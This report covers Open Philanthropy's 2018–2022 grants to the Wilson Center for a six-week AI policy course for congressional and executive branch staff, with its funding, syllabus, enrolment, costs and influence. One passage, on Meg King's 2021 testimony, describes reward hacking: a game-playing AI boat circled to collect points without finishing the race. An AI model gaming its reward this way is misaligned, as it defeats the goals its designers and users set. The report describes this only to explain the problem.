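# Open Philanthropy's grants to the Wilson Center for AI policy training, 2018–2022

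## The five grants and the reasons given for them

Between July 2018 and January 2022, the US grantmaker Open Philanthropy recommended five grants totaling about $3.57 million to the Wilson Center, a think tank in Washington, D.C. The grants were for teaching congressional aides, executive branch officials, and some members of Congress about artificial intelligence. The first three paid for seminars, and the last two for what the funder called a training program.

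Most of Open Philanthropy's money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The organization has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving. Alexander Berger and Emily Oehlsen, two of its leaders, write in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* that it began supporting AI safety in 2015, when few philanthropists worked on the subject. Critics later objected to its ties to AI companies, but in 2018 it was little known in Washington technology policy.

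Congress created the Woodrow Wilson International Center for Scholars, or Wilson Center, in 1968 as the official memorial to President Wilson. It is a nonpartisan, partly governmental institute that hosts more than 150 scholars a year. The president appoints ten of its trustees, and others, such as the secretary of state and the librarian of Congress, serve because of the office they hold. According to the Wilson Center's *Budget Justifications for the Fiscal Year 2023* (2022), the yearly federal appropriation covered about a third of its activities. Grants, gifts and endowment income paid for most of the rest.

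The Center's Science and Technology Innovation Program (STIP) ran the AI course. STIP studied how new technologies affect international relations, with subjects ranging from AI to 5G networks to space. It also designed educational games about public policy. Its "Technology Labs" were six-week seminar series for government staff, mainly on cybersecurity and AI.

### Amounts and dates

Open Philanthropy published a short page on each grant, and Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, lists the same grants on its site.

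| Date | Amount | Term | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2018 | $400,000 | Two years | A series of in-depth AI policy seminars |
| February 2020 | $368,440 | Two years | Continued support for the seminars |
| June 2020 | $496,540 | Not stated | Additional seminars in the series |
| April 2021 | $291,214 | Not stated | A pilot of an AI policy training program |
| January 2022 | $2,011,251 (first listed at $2,023,322) | Two years | The training program, for congressional staff and other policymakers |

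The three seminar grants total $1,264,980 and the two training grants total $2,302,465, for a combined $3,567,445. The last grant is 56 percent of the combined amount.

The grants were unevenly spaced. Open Philanthropy renewed its support in February 2020, some months before the first grant's two years ran out, and added nearly half a million dollars more in June. The two awards brought its commitments in the first half of 2020 to $864,980, more than twice the original grant. Open Philanthropy did not explain why the June award followed so soon.

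Open Philanthropy first listed the January 2022 grant at $2,023,322, then in July 2025 lowered the amount to $2,011,251, the figure also given in Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Training Program (2022)*. The Center may have returned the difference of $12,071, or 0.6 percent of the grant, because it had not spent it. It had shrunk to a handful of staff that April, after the March executive order described in E&E News' *Trump-targeted DC think tank cancels programs*. The funder has corrected an amount for this reason before. Longterm Wiki's *Study and Training Related to AI Policy Careers*, a copy of another Open Philanthropy grant record, includes a note that the amount reflects $700 returned in September 2020. But no source gives this reason for the Wilson Center grant. The grant's two years should also have ended around the start of 2024, so the Center would have had to keep the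 unspent money for more than a year afterwards.

### The grants beside the Center's other money

In fiscal 2021 (October 2020 through September 2021), the Center raised about $14 million in gifts restricted to particular programs, mostly from foundations, and nearly $3 million in unrestricted gifts. The April 2021 pilot grant equaled about 2 percent of the restricted total.

The January 2022 grant, by contrast, comes to about $1 million a year if spread evenly over its two years. The Wilson Center expected to spend $10.6 million of private money on all its programs, projects and fellowships in fiscal 2022, so one year's share of the grant, which was for a single course, equaled nearly a tenth of that. Private money also paid for about two-thirds of the Center's staff. For comparison, the president requested $14.9 million from Congress for the whole Center in fiscal 2023.

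While the early grants were running, the White House tried to end the Center's federal appropriation. The Office of Management and Budget's *Major Savings and Reforms, Fiscal Year 2020* (2019) stated that only a handful of the 1,835 think tanks in the United States received a direct appropriation. It argued that the Center already drew two-thirds of its funding from elsewhere and could carry on in a more limited way with grants and contracts, like the roughly 400 other think tanks in Washington. The White House asked for $8.2 million to close out the federally funded operations, and made the same request a year later in *Major Savings and Reforms, Fiscal Year 2021* (2020).

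The Center had to submit matching plans. Its *FY 2020 Federal Budget Request* (2019) and *FY 2021 Federal Budget Request* (2020) both describe ending the federally funded fellowships and dismissing federal employees in groups. If Congress had agreed, the Center would have depended almost entirely on outside grants and contracts.

Congress instead raised the appropriation from $12 million in fiscal 2019 to $14 million in fiscal 2020, and kept it there the following year. Restricted gifts fell from about $19 million in fiscal 2020, according to the Wilson Center's *Budget Justifications for the Fiscal Year 2022* (2021), to about $14 million in fiscal 2021. The proposals may have given the Center a reason to look harder for donors, but private gifts did not cover a larger share of its budget in those years. The Center also told Congress that the appropriation reassures donors that they are giving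 to an established national institution. If that is right, losing the appropriation would have made gifts harder to raise when the Center needed them most.

Open Philanthropy mentions none of this in its grant descriptions, although the second White House proposal went to Congress in the same month as the second grant. The appropriation did affect what a donor was paying for, because it gave the course an official standing that an ordinary nonprofit would lack. In its *Budget Justifications for the Fiscal Year 2024* (2023), the Wilson Center called its charter and appropriation a safeguard of nonpartisan research and said it disclosed every gift of $1,000 or more on its website.

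### Why the funder chose training

The fullest account of what Open Philanthropy hoped to achieve by funding work on AI policy is *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far*, a December 2020 post by Luke Muehlhauser, the official who investigated at least the first four grants. He wrote it after the three seminar grants and before the two training grants, so it explains the seminar grants in retrospect.

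Open Philanthropy wanted to improve the outcome of what it calls transformative AI, meaning software that changes the course of the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The definition depends on the size of the effect, so even a narrow system can qualify. Muehlhauser gives a worst-case example in which the United States and Russia automate key parts of nuclear command with quite narrow AI systems, which then cause an unintended nuclear war. He thought this unlikely, but the systems would count as transformative under his definition. Berger and Oehlsen recall that in 2016 Open Philanthropy put the chance of transformative AI within 20 years at 10 percent or more.

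Muehlhauser opens with a precedent from 1991, when the Carnegie and MacArthur foundations paid for a task force on the Soviet Union's nuclear arsenal as the country broke up. Carnegie's president arranged for the experts who wrote its report to brief Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. Later that year the two senators introduced the bill that paid to secure and dismantle former Soviet weapons, and by 2013 the resulting program had eliminated more than 7,600 warheads. The precedent resembles the Wilson Center course in that a foundation put experts in front of lawmakers, but these experts arrived with a specific proposal, which they then helped to draft. Muehlhauser uses the story only to show how much technology policy can achieve, and he allows that Open Philanthropy might never fund anything as effective. It was willing to take that risk under a policy it calls hits-based giving, which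 accepts that many grants may achieve little for the sake of a few large successes.

The difficulty was knowing what to ask lawmakers for. Muehlhauser asks whether tighter AI regulation in the United States and Europe would lower the risk of catastrophe, or raise it by letting countries with weaker safety standards take the lead. He asks the same about speeding up AI development in general. Faster growth might make politics less zero-sum but would also leave less time to prepare. In such cases, a funder is unsure whether it can reach its goal and whether reaching it would do good or harm in the long run. Muehlhauser calls the second doubt "sign uncertainty" because the effect could be positive or negative.

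Muehlhauser uses a hypothetical $1 million grant to show why sign uncertainty matters to a funder. The grant has a 60 percent chance of achieving nothing and a 40 percent chance of producing 100 units of some social benefit, so its expected value is 40 units, at $25,000 per unit. If the 40 percent instead splits into a 30 percent chance of 100 units of benefit and a 10 percent chance of 100 units of harm, the expected value drops to 20 units and the cost per unit doubles to $50,000. Open Philanthropy compares its grants against a minimum return per dollar, and Muehlhauser writes that sign uncertainty often pushes a goal below that minimum.

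The funder therefore leaned towards four kinds of work. It paid for research into how AI might develop and which policy goals would help. It supported research and advocacy for the few goals it already favored, such as better methods for establishing that an advanced AI system is reliable. It helped build the field through scholarships and career advice for people who wanted to work on the problem. Finally, it funded training and advice for governments, companies and others. In this last group, Muehlhauser names the Wilson Center and CSET, a research center on technology and security at Georgetown University.

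Muehlhauser does not explain why sign uncertainty favors training. Presumably, a funder that cannot tell whether stricter regulation would help has little reason to pay for a campaign for it, but can still believe that officials who understand the technology will make better choices, even if the funder does not know which choices those are. The Wilson Center also did not have to share the funder's worries. Muehlhauser says that Open Philanthropy would fund work on immediate policy questions, by grantees with no interest in transformative AI, if it thought the work had a decent chance of improving the eventual outcome.

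The weak point in this reasoning is that somebody has to decide what the staff learn. Muehlhauser wanted training to cover subjects such as technological competition between great powers. A course on that subject could leave a congressional aide keener on international safety agreements, or keener on beating China. Training still leaves uncertainty about whether the effect is good or bad, but moves it to a later stage, when the staff act on what they have learned. Muehlhauser seems to accept this. He lists the Wilson Center seminars among work that he suspects has improved the odds of a good outcome, but adds in a footnote that each item presumably did so only very slightly, and typically with some of that uncertainty remaining.

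In the same list, Muehlhauser describes the Center's AI seminar series as being for congressional staff, executive branch staff and some members of Congress. The seminars funded by the first three grants were thus the staff course itself rather than a program of public talks. Open Philanthropy's pages on those grants refer only to "in-depth AI policy seminars" and do not identify the audience.

Looking back on the same period, Berger and Oehlsen quote Muehlhauser's questions about regulation and say that the uncertainty led Open Philanthropy to support academic research, new policy institutions and training for people entering the field. They do not mention courses for serving officials, which suggests that the Wilson Center grants were a minor part of the strategy, though they may have omitted the courses only to keep the summary short.

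### How the stated purpose changed

The grant pages are about a paragraph each, much shorter than Muehlhauser's post, and contain no targets, budgets or numbers of participants. Wilson Center staff reviewed at least the first four before publication, so their descriptions were acceptable to both organizations.

In 2018 Open Philanthropy gave two reasons for funding the seminars. They could inform AI policy discussion and decision-making in Washington, and they could "help identify and empower influential experts in those discussions," which it called a key part of its AI policy strategy. It did not say who the experts were. They might have been the specialists who taught the sessions, or staff members who left knowing more about AI than their colleagues.

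Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures give different reasons for the February 2020 grant. Open Philanthropy repeats its 2018 wording, while Good Ventures' *Wilson Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (February 2020)* says the funder hoped to "raise the salience of AI policy" among Washington policymakers and to empower "one or more influential thinkers." A course can inform people already working on AI legislation without raising the subject's salience, which would mean getting policymakers to give AI more attention than they otherwise would. A funder that expected AI to rival the Industrial Revolution had an obvious interest in getting them to do so. Neither organization explains the discrepancy, but Good Ventures' text says that Open Philanthropy "continues to believe" in this purpose, so it may preserve earlier wording. The two accounts agree again for the next grant, where Good Ventures' *Wilson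 Center — AI Policy Seminar Series (June 2020)* uses the milder language about informing discussion.

Open Philanthropy gave neither of these reasons for the 2022 grant. It wrote instead that the program's ultimate goal was to increase policymakers' access to technical AI expertise. This plainer aim puts the staff's needs first, and a congressional office might have stated it for itself. It leaves out the idea of finding influential people and strengthening their position. Open Philanthropy still placed the grant under its program on potential risks from advanced AI, so it is unclear whether its thinking had changed or only its wording.

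Neither set of reasons covers the 2021 pilot. Open Philanthropy says only that the money was "to pilot an AI policy training program," and Good Ventures adds nothing. The Center had by then been running AI seminars for government staff for more than two years, and no source explains what the pilot added. The Center's March 2022 budget document describes extras for people who had finished a seminar series, including private briefings, workshops and study trips, but does not connect them with this grant. The funder was evidently satisfied with the pilot, because nine months later it recommended a grant nearly seven times as large. No source reports a later grant for the course or explains whether the Center asked for a renewal.

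## How the six-week AI course worked

Meg King, STIP's director in 2021, founded the Technology Labs, including the AI course, which the Center called the AI Lab. Like many of the course's students, she had been a congressional aide. According to her Wilson Center staff biography, *Meg King*, she worked until 2011 as a senior aide to the chair of a House subcommittee on intelligence and terrorism risk, negotiating the introduction of a cybersecurity bill and steering a law against over-classification to passage. She also managed international work for the Pentagon's Cooperative Threat Reduction program, which grew out of the Nunn–Lugar bill that Muehlhauser cites as a precedent. No source connects this with the grants.

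Three months before the largest grant, Meg King testified to the House Financial Services Committee's task force on AI. She argued that companies had little incentive to consider ethics while developing a product, and that no enforceable standards existed for testing AI systems (King 2021, *Prepared Testimony of Meg King*). She suggested that lawmakers ask why a company had built a system, what results it intended, how the system could fail, and how people could report and correct errors. She thought AI was far better than people at some specific tasks but was still narrow and broke "in unpredictable ways at unpredictable times."

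King did not set out the course's aims separately in that testimony. The nonprofit EqualAI interviewed her soon afterwards for a podcast episode, *Meg King of the Wilson Center*, whose full title includes the question of who is making sure that policymakers can "speak AI." That phrase is probably a fair summary of the course, which taught staff enough to question the people who build and sell AI systems but did not train them to build any.

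### Getting in

The AI Lab was free, but staff had to apply. It ran as two series, one for Congress and one for the executive branch. The Center sought mid- to senior-level staff for both, but also took "exceptional rising leaders" with a keen interest in AI. The Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab*, the course's web page as of autumn 2024, lists as requirements a strong understanding of how Congress or the executive branch works and the ambition to shape national security policy. The second requirement is surprising, since the page also presents AI as an issue for finance, health and education.

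The Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab FAQ* welcomes applicants who have little experience of AI but hope to work on it. This makes sense because congressional aides may cover several subjects and pick up new ones at short notice. Applicants could include a letter of recommendation from a member of Congress, or from a chief of staff or other supervisor if the member had no time to write one. They could reuse a letter already submitted for the Center's cybersecurity course or foreign policy fellowship.

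The Center planned to accept no more than 25 people for each "session," which presumably meant each six-week series. According to the AI Lab FAQ, it strongly preferred people working on Capitol Hill, including fellows and executive branch employees on loan to a congressional office. The Wilson Center's *FAQ* for all the Technology Labs has the same cap but directs executive branch staff to their own AI series and excludes staff of foreign governments. Neither FAQ gives the number of applicants, so it is unclear how selective the course was.

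### Six Friday afternoons

Each series had six sessions. By 2022 they ran from 2 to 4 p.m. on Fridays, for a total of 12 hours of teaching. The Center does not explain why it chose Fridays, though Congress seldom votes on Friday afternoons. The sessions were not always in consecutive weeks. In summer 2020, the course skipped the Friday before July 4.

Stanford University ran a better-known course for congressional staff. Stanford HAI's *Congressional Boot Camp on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), the program booklet for that August, lists 16 sessions over three days on or near the California campus. Staff had to leave Washington to attend, whereas they could fit the Wilson Center's course around their work.

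The Center recruited outside experts from companies, universities, government and nonprofits to teach the sessions. The clearest description of their preparation is in the Wilson Center's *AI Lab Session Leader*, an undated call for someone to teach "National Security, AI, and Innovation." The teacher would develop a two-hour presentation with STIP staff and give it three times. Before each seminar, the teacher and staff would meet to revise the material using feedback from earlier sessions. The teacher would also keep a reading list up to date and answer questions from officials and former participants. Applicants had to state the pay they wanted.

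For this session, the Center was looking for a policy specialist more than a computer scientist. It wanted at least seven years' experience in technology policy for the role, and preferred people who had served in government or the military. It also asked for a "deep technical background," but would accept one in political science, economics or international affairs.

The Center's invitations do not name the teachers. The one clue in King's testimony is a quotation from a 2017 paper that she attributes to "one of the Wilson Center's machine learning experts." The paper has five authors, including Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Stuart Russell, and she does not say which one she means or whether that person taught the course. The paper is about how difficult it is to tell an AI system what to do. Designers write a reward function, a formula that scores the system's behavior, with certain situations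 in mind. The system then pursues the same score in situations they did not foresee. One of King's examples is a boat in a racing game that circled in place to collect points instead of finishing the race, a behavior researchers call reward hacking.

The Wilson Center ran its course off the record and did not print participants' last names, even when quoting their praise. Stanford's booklet, by contrast, names the speakers at every session and includes biographies of the congressional staff who attended. The off-the-record rule presumably made it easier for a senior aide to ask a basic question, or for a company's engineer to admit a product's flaws. But it also means outsiders have to judge the teaching mainly from session titles and the Center's own descriptions.

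The course met in person until the pandemic. On June 1, 2020, the Wilson Center (2020) announced that its sixth AI series would be online, starting on June 12. The executive branch series of fall 2022 was still online, and an undated version of the Wilson Center's Technology Labs page describes online sessions as the norm. The course returned to the classroom in 2024, but only partly at first. A mid-2024 version of the Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab* lists four sessions of each upcoming series at the Center and two on Zoom.

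The course was therefore online for most of the period covered by the two training grants. Meeting online matters less for lectures than for getting to know people, which was part of what the Center offered. Its fall 2022 invitation promised participants "a new network of AI experts to rely upon." Good Ventures gives a similar purpose for the January 2022 grant, to increase policymakers' access to technical expertise.

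### What participants did in class

The Center called an interactive exercise a critical part of the course. By 2024, one of the six sessions was a workshop in data science and machine learning. King's testimony describes three exercises from 2021 or earlier. In one, participants used a language model, a program that produces text, to write what she called the first legislation drafted by AI. In another, they loaded a picture into a generative adversarial network, an image generator made of two neural networks trained against each other. One network makes images, and the other tries to tell them from real ones. For one picture, the generator produced a distorted monster instead of a person.

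The third exercise was less spectacular but probably more useful to people who have to read claims about AI products. Participants worked with a toy model that predicted whether a package would arrive on time. They studied why accuracy matters and tried to improve the predictions by changing the variables the model used, such as the product's weight and the month of purchase.

A teacher might explain accuracy with invented numbers. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 past packages arrived on time and 100 were late. A program that ignores all the data and predicts "on time" for every package is right 90 percent of the time, but it never catches a late one. A second program uses weight and month to flag 150 packages as likely to be late. It catches 70 of the 100 late packages, misses 30, and raises 80 false alarms. With 110 mistakes, it is right 89 percent of the time, so its accuracy is slightly lower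 than the first program's even though only the second program helps find late packages.

Changing the variables shows which ones the second program's predictions depend on. Removing the month will make the predictions worse if many of the late packages were bought in December, while removing weight will change almost nothing if it has little to do with delays. The same reasoning applies to a system that screens benefit claims for fraud. An aide who hears that it is 90 percent accurate can ask how common fraud is, how many honest claimants the system flags, and which facts about claimants it uses.

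### How the syllabus changed

No detailed syllabus from the first two years of the grants has been found. The earliest list of topics is in the June 2020 announcement, and the next is in the Wilson Center's emailed invitation, *Executive Branch AI Lab* (2022). Only the 2024 list gives a title for each of the six sessions.

| Series | Published topics |
|---|---|
| Summer 2020, Congress | What machine learning is; how neural networks work; current and future uses of autonomous intelligent systems; the main players in AI; what AI will mean for national security |
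| Fall 2022, executive branch | Machine learning; neural networks; bias in AI systems; China's role in AI; emerging research and applications |
| 2024, both branches | AI 101, an introduction; bias, transparency and fairness; a practical workshop on data science and machine learning; national security and innovation; China; AI 102, on how people use AI |

Most of these lists include the technical basics and national security. The 2020 list does not name China or bias, but both are topics in 2022 and each has its own session in 2024. The change may be smaller than it looks, because the 2020 list has only five questions for six sessions. China may have come up under "main players," and a teacher could have covered bias under any of the five.

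The 2024 session titles do not mention chatbots or generative AI, although ChatGPT had made both familiar by then. Teachers could easily have included them in AI 101 or AI 102. The Center's advertising changed even less than its session titles. In spring 2025, the course's web page, the Wilson Center's *Artificial Intelligence Lab*, still had the five questions of summer 2020, almost word for word. The page then also still showed the 2024 session titles, including the one on bias.

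### Masterclasses and other extras for alumni

Participants who attended at least five of the six sessions joined the alumni network. The Meridian International Center, which now runs the course, has kept the same threshold for its certificate, according to its page for applicants. During the six weeks, participants could also consult the Wilson Center's resident scholars. Private briefings, workshops, roundtables and study trips followed the course. The Wilson Center did not publish where the trips went or how many people took part.

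The masterclasses are better documented. They were single seminars on narrower subjects, such as semiconductors, 5G networks, AI safety or space technology, and were also open to alumni of the Center's foreign policy fellowship. The Wilson Center's *AI, Semiconductors, and the Importance of Technology Education for Policymakers* describes a two-part masterclass on AI chips. Its author, Donald McLellan, was a partner at the investment firm BDT & MSD and co-chaired one of the Center's advisory groups.

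The first part covered uses of AI in the chip industry, from designing chips to packaging them. The second covered the chips that AI runs on. Both parts were private so that people could speak freely. Staff could question industry experts, and the experts heard what worried policymakers.

One lesson covered the "AI triad" of data, algorithms and computing power. Participants learned how specialized AI chips differ from general-purpose processors, and why demand for them was growing so fast. According to Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, an increase of roughly 40 percent a year. McLellan writes that between 2012 and 2018 the computing power used to train AI models doubled every 3.4 months, or more than elevenfold a year. Denser chips alone could not have supplied that much computing power, so developers also had to use many more chips, or chips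 designed specifically for AI.

The masterclass then covered AI chip production, which an aide working on export controls or factory subsidies would need to know about. Many companies were designing AI chips, but production remained a bottleneck. The two most advanced manufacturers, TSMC and Samsung, made their chips mostly in Taiwan and South Korea, and AI chips were only a small fraction of their output.

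McLellan's other themes are policy advice rather than technical instruction. He calls for the United States to act urgently on weaknesses in the chip supply chain, for immigration policy that attracts talent, and for measures that give smaller companies access to AI platforms and data. He also warns that intervening late could hinder investment. These positions are common in the technology industry. Because he presents them as themes that emerged from the sessions, it is hard to tell which came from the teachers, which from the discussion, and which from McLellan himself.

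Members of Congress had separate, shorter sessions. In her oral testimony, King announced a series of individual AI trainings for them, starting the following month. By March 2024 the Wilson Center had expanded this offer. Its *Budget Justification for the Fiscal Year 2025* (2024) mentions "flash briefings," one-on-one briefings, and an "AI Primer" series run with the Congressional AI Caucus. Staff could also attend the primers, which included formal sessions with experts and more candid ones.

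### The Advanced AI Lab

In 2024 the Center added a second six-week course for people who had completed the first. It scheduled one pilot for congressional alumni from late June to late August, and another for executive branch alumni from early September to mid-October. The last grant's term should have ended by then, so Open Philanthropy may not have paid for the new course.

A Wilson Center application form, which gives a January deadline but no year, lists six sessions. Three cover the development of frontier AI, safety and security, and what deepfakes and disinformation mean for democracy. The other three cover AI's connections to cybersecurity, scientific discovery and open-source software.

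The introductory course explained what AI is and how it affects national security. The advanced course dealt more with the most capable new models and what people might do with them. It also had a separate session on AI safety, which doesn't appear in any of the lists for the introductory course. Safety had come up before, since it was among the masterclass subjects and King had talked about reward hacking in 2021. But an official who took only the introductory course might have heard little about it.

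Admission was stricter too. All six sessions listed on the form were in person, and the Center gave priority to applicants who could attend every one. It expected to turn away a second applicant from the same office because it wanted a mix of backgrounds.

The Center scheduled another Advanced AI Lab for spring 2025, with sessions on March 21 and 28, April 4, 11 and 25, and May 2. The last four dates fell in the weeks when the Center was losing nearly all its staff, and no source records whether those sessions took place.

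## How many staff it reached and what it changed in Congress

No published source gives a separate count of the people who took the AI Lab or evaluates what the course did for them. The Wilson Center published totals for its Tech Labs, the group of courses that includes the AI Lab, and these set rough limits on the number of AI Lab participants. There is less evidence of influence on Congress, and most of it comes from the Center itself.

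### The published counts

The Tech Labs began with cybersecurity. The trade magazine FCW's *Think tank to school Hill staffers on cyber* (2016) reported the launch that January of a Congressional Cybersecurity Lab led by Meg King. Any total that starts in 2016 therefore includes cybersecurity students, some of whom finished before Open Philanthropy made its first grant in July 2018.

The only count that covers AI alone dates from June 2020, when the Wilson Center announced its sixth AI series. If the Center kept to its cap of 25 people per series, the six series had at most 150 places. Nearly all of these places probably went to congressional staff, because in December 2020 the Center still wrote that seminars for executive branch staff were coming "soon."

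| Date | Count | Whom it covers |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | At most about 150 places | Six AI series, probably all for Congress |
| 2022 | 215 people in one year | All Tech Labs |
| March 2023 | More than 800 alumni | All Tech Labs since 2016 |
| March 2024 | More than 1,000 alumni | All Tech Labs since 2016 |
| Spring 2025 | More than 1,200 participants | All Tech Labs since 2016 |
| 2026 | About 1,500 participants | All Tech Labs since 2016 |

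The later totals combine the AI and cybersecurity courses, and congressional and executive branch staff. Some count alumni, who had met the attendance requirement, while others count participants, who may not have. Someone who took both courses may appear twice. The 2026 figure is the least well documented. It implies about 300 new participants in at most a year and a half, and the course had no host institution for part of that time.

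The totals show that the labs grew. According to the Wilson Center's annual report, 215 government staff attended in 2022. The Center reported 800 alumni in March 2023, which leaves about 585 for 2016 through 2021, or just under 100 a year. Attendance in 2022, the year of Open Philanthropy's largest grant, was therefore roughly double the earlier average. The grant may well have paid for some of the growth, but the Center had also recently opened the labs to the executive branch, and online teaching made it easier to attend.

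The total of 215 people also casts doubt on the cap of 25 per class. With that cap, 215 people would fill nearly nine six-week courses. The Wilson Center wrote that it staggered its courses through the year, and nine courses run end to end would take 54 weeks. Either some courses overlapped, some classes had more than 25 people, or the 215 includes people who came only to other events. The cap is more plausible for the early classes, which met in person, but 150 is still an estimate.

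The Wilson Center's budget documents do not show how many staff the labs reached. The *FY 2023 President Budget*, from March 2022, describes the labs without giving a headcount, and the requests of March 2023 and March 2024 give only the combined alumni totals.

The 2022 annual report gives a party breakdown for a still larger group, the 1,889 graduates of the Tech Labs and the Center's Foreign Policy Fellowship combined. Of these, 52 percent were Democrats, 43 percent Republicans and 5 percent independents. A year later, the Wilson Center reported almost the same split for "more than" 1,800 graduates. It may have reused an old number, since the combined total should have passed 2,000 by then if the labs were adding about 200 people a year. The split suggests that the Center's training for Hill staff drew on both parties. But more than half of the 1,889 had probably taken the fellowship,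 and the party split in the AI class could have been quite different.

### Grant money per participant

Open Philanthropy's five grants totaled $3,567,445, or about $2,970 for each of the 1,200 participants. This is a rough minimum for the grant money spent per AI participant, because the grants were for AI training but the 1,200 include cybersecurity students and people who took a course before the grants began. If only half of them had taken the AI course, the figure would be about $5,950.

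If the first grant, of $400,000, paid for all six AI series through summer 2020 and every place was filled, it came to about $2,700 a place. The figure would be higher if some places were empty or some of the series came before the grant. If the Center spent the two-year training grant evenly, it spent half of it, about $1,006,000, in 2022, or about $4,700 for each of the 215 people who attended any lab that year. The amount per AI participant would probably be higher, since some of the 215 were studying cybersecurity.

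The apparent rise in cost per student may come from spending on other activities. The Center offered its alumni more over time, including masterclasses and study trips, and it briefed members of Congress separately. If the grant paid for some of this, dividing the grant by the number of students overstates the cost of a classroom place.

Calculating the true cost per graduate would require the number of different people who completed an AI series during the grant period and the total the Center spent teaching them, including money from other donors and a share of the salaries and office space that the federal appropriation covered. To judge what its own money added, Open Philanthropy would also need to know how many of these people the Center would have trained without the grants.

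### Whether Congress needed the help

The case that Congress needed such training is fairly strong. In a 2016 survey of senior congressional staff, 81 percent called access to high-quality, nonpartisan policy expertise "very important," but only 24 percent were "very satisfied" with what they had. Maya Kornberg and Martha Kinsella cite the survey in a 2023 report for the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute at New York University.

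Kornberg and Kinsella trace much of the shortage to cuts that Congress made to its own budget. In 1995 it stopped funding the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised it on science and technology. Between 1994 and 2015 the Congressional Research Service lost more than 27 percent of its employees, and the Government Accountability Office lost nearly 35 percent. The staff of the House science committee shrank by almost 45 percent over about the same period. Only 2 percent of congressional staff have doctorates.

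The survey predates the grants by two years, however, and the question was about policy expertise in general. Some of the 76 percent who were not "very satisfied" may have been fairly content. Congress had also begun to rebuild its own capacity while the Wilson Center was teaching. GAO's science and technology team grew from 49 people in 2019 to 157 in August 2023. Kornberg and Kinsella want Congress to go further by creating a hub inside GAO that would find outside experts and screen them for conflicts of interest, but they do not propose more courses run by think tanks.

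Some evidence also suggests that staff wanted this particular course. According to the Center's 2023 annual report, demand for the Tech Labs rose by nearly 60 percent as Congress turned its attention to AI, though the report does not specify whether "demand" means applications. Attendance is better evidence of interest than praise in a press release, because aides who give up six Friday afternoons presumably expect to learn something useful.

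### The AI Caucus graduates

The course's closest link to legislation is the Senate AI Caucus, a forum on AI policy that Republican Senator Rob Portman and Democratic Senator Martin Heinrich founded in 2019. Two graduates of the Tech Labs staffed the caucus, according to the Wilson Center's account of a panel it held on December 3, 2020.

The panel discussed the AI agenda for the 117th Congress, which began the following month. The Wilson Center's event page, *Assessing the AI Agenda*, lists four speakers, all congressional aides. Sam Mulopulos worked for Portman and Sean Duggan for Heinrich. Dahlia Sokolov was staff director of the House science subcommittee on research and technology, and Mike Richards was deputy chief of staff to Representative Pete Olson. The Center wrote that graduates of the labs were among the panelists but did not say which ones. Mulopulos and Duggan worked for the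 caucus's founders, so they may be the two graduates who staffed it.

The defense authorization act for 2021 included two of the caucus's initiatives. The Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act, first introduced in May 2019, set up a national program of AI research and a White House office to coordinate it. The other, a bill from the caucus's co-chairs, created a task force to plan a national cloud where scientists and students could get computing power for AI research. Mulopulos told the audience that all of the caucus's initiatives stood to become law by the end of that Congress.

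At least two people who had taken a Tech Lab held jobs close to successful AI legislation, a better record than most short courses have. But the Center does not say whether they took the AI course or the cybersecurity one, or whether they took it before they began working on AI. An aide whose senator is starting an AI caucus has an obvious reason to sign up for an AI course, so the job may have led to the course rather than the reverse. Nobody credits the training with a bill, a clause or a vote in the panel remarks that the Center quotes.

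The panelists' priorities also differed from the funder's main concern. They discussed science education, military recruitment, trade, and competition with China. Several wanted common definitions and standards for trustworthy AI, with a leading role for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. They mostly used "safety" to mean avoiding bias and making AI systems easier to explain. Such standards could still help with more dangerous systems later, and Open Philanthropy was willing to fund work on immediate questions for similar reasons. But nothing in the Center's account suggests that the course led these aides to think about AI that could change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

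### What a participant said, and what a test would show

The most direct claim of influence comes from a participant identified only as Ryan, whom the Center quoted in its June 2020 press release. He said the AI Lab had helped his office decide how to prioritize AI and "whether to sponsor AI-related bills or not," and had put him in touch with important people in the field. Another participant, Allison, called it some of the best training she had ever received, and praised the experts, the size of the group and the networking.

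Ryan describes a decision that the course informed, and his phrase "or not" leaves open that his office decided against a bill because of the course. But he names neither the office nor any bill, so outsiders can't check whether the office acted differently. The Center also chose the quotation for an announcement inviting people to register, so it had no reason to quote participants who found the course useless.

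The Center withheld graduates' last names, so outsiders cannot match graduates to the bills their offices sponsored. Apart from the unnamed caucus aides, no source links a graduate to a specific AI bill.

Even a full list of graduates would not show what the course achieved, because staff chose to apply, and some may have done so because their offices were already planning AI bills. Suppose that 10 of the 25 offices in a class later sponsor an AI bill, compared with 4 of 25 similar offices that never applied. The course would seem to have produced six extra sponsors, but it produced at most one if nine of the ten offices were already planning a bill when their aides applied.

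The Center was well placed to run a fairer test. If it had more qualified applicants than places, it could have chosen among them by lottery, given everyone the same short quiz on AI before and after the six weeks, and compared the two groups' bills, amendments and hearing questions a year later. With 25 people in a class, it would have needed to combine several classes to detect anything but a large effect. A survey of graduates a year or two later would have been cheaper, though less convincing.

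Neither the Center nor Open Philanthropy appears to have published evidence of the course's effects, such as test scores, a follow-up survey or a comparison with staff who did not take it. They may have collected such evidence privately, since Open Philanthropy had some reason to follow its pilot grant with a much larger one. Judging by the public evidence, the course could plausibly have helped some offices handle AI bills with more confidence, but there is no good basis for saying that it changed what Congress passed.

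Staff turnover makes any effect harder to trace. Kornberg and Kinsella write that congressional staff change jobs often, partly because of poor pay. An aide trained in 2019 may have left by the time Congress began working seriously on AI in 2023. Former aides often go to federal agencies, companies or lobbying firms, where they may still use what they learned, but the office that sent them no longer benefits.

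### From the Wilson Center to Meridian

On March 14, 2025, President Trump ordered the Wilson Center and six other federal bodies to cut back to what the law required of them. In early April, about 130 of the Center's staff were put on leave. The Center had asked Congress to fund 57 federal positions for that fiscal year, so more than half of those put on leave were probably paid with private money, which the White House had once said could keep the Center running.

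The Wilson Center was still advertising AI courses when this happened. Applications for a summer series for Congress had opened on March 31, and the first class was due on May 16. A series for the executive branch was to follow in July. No source records that either series took place.

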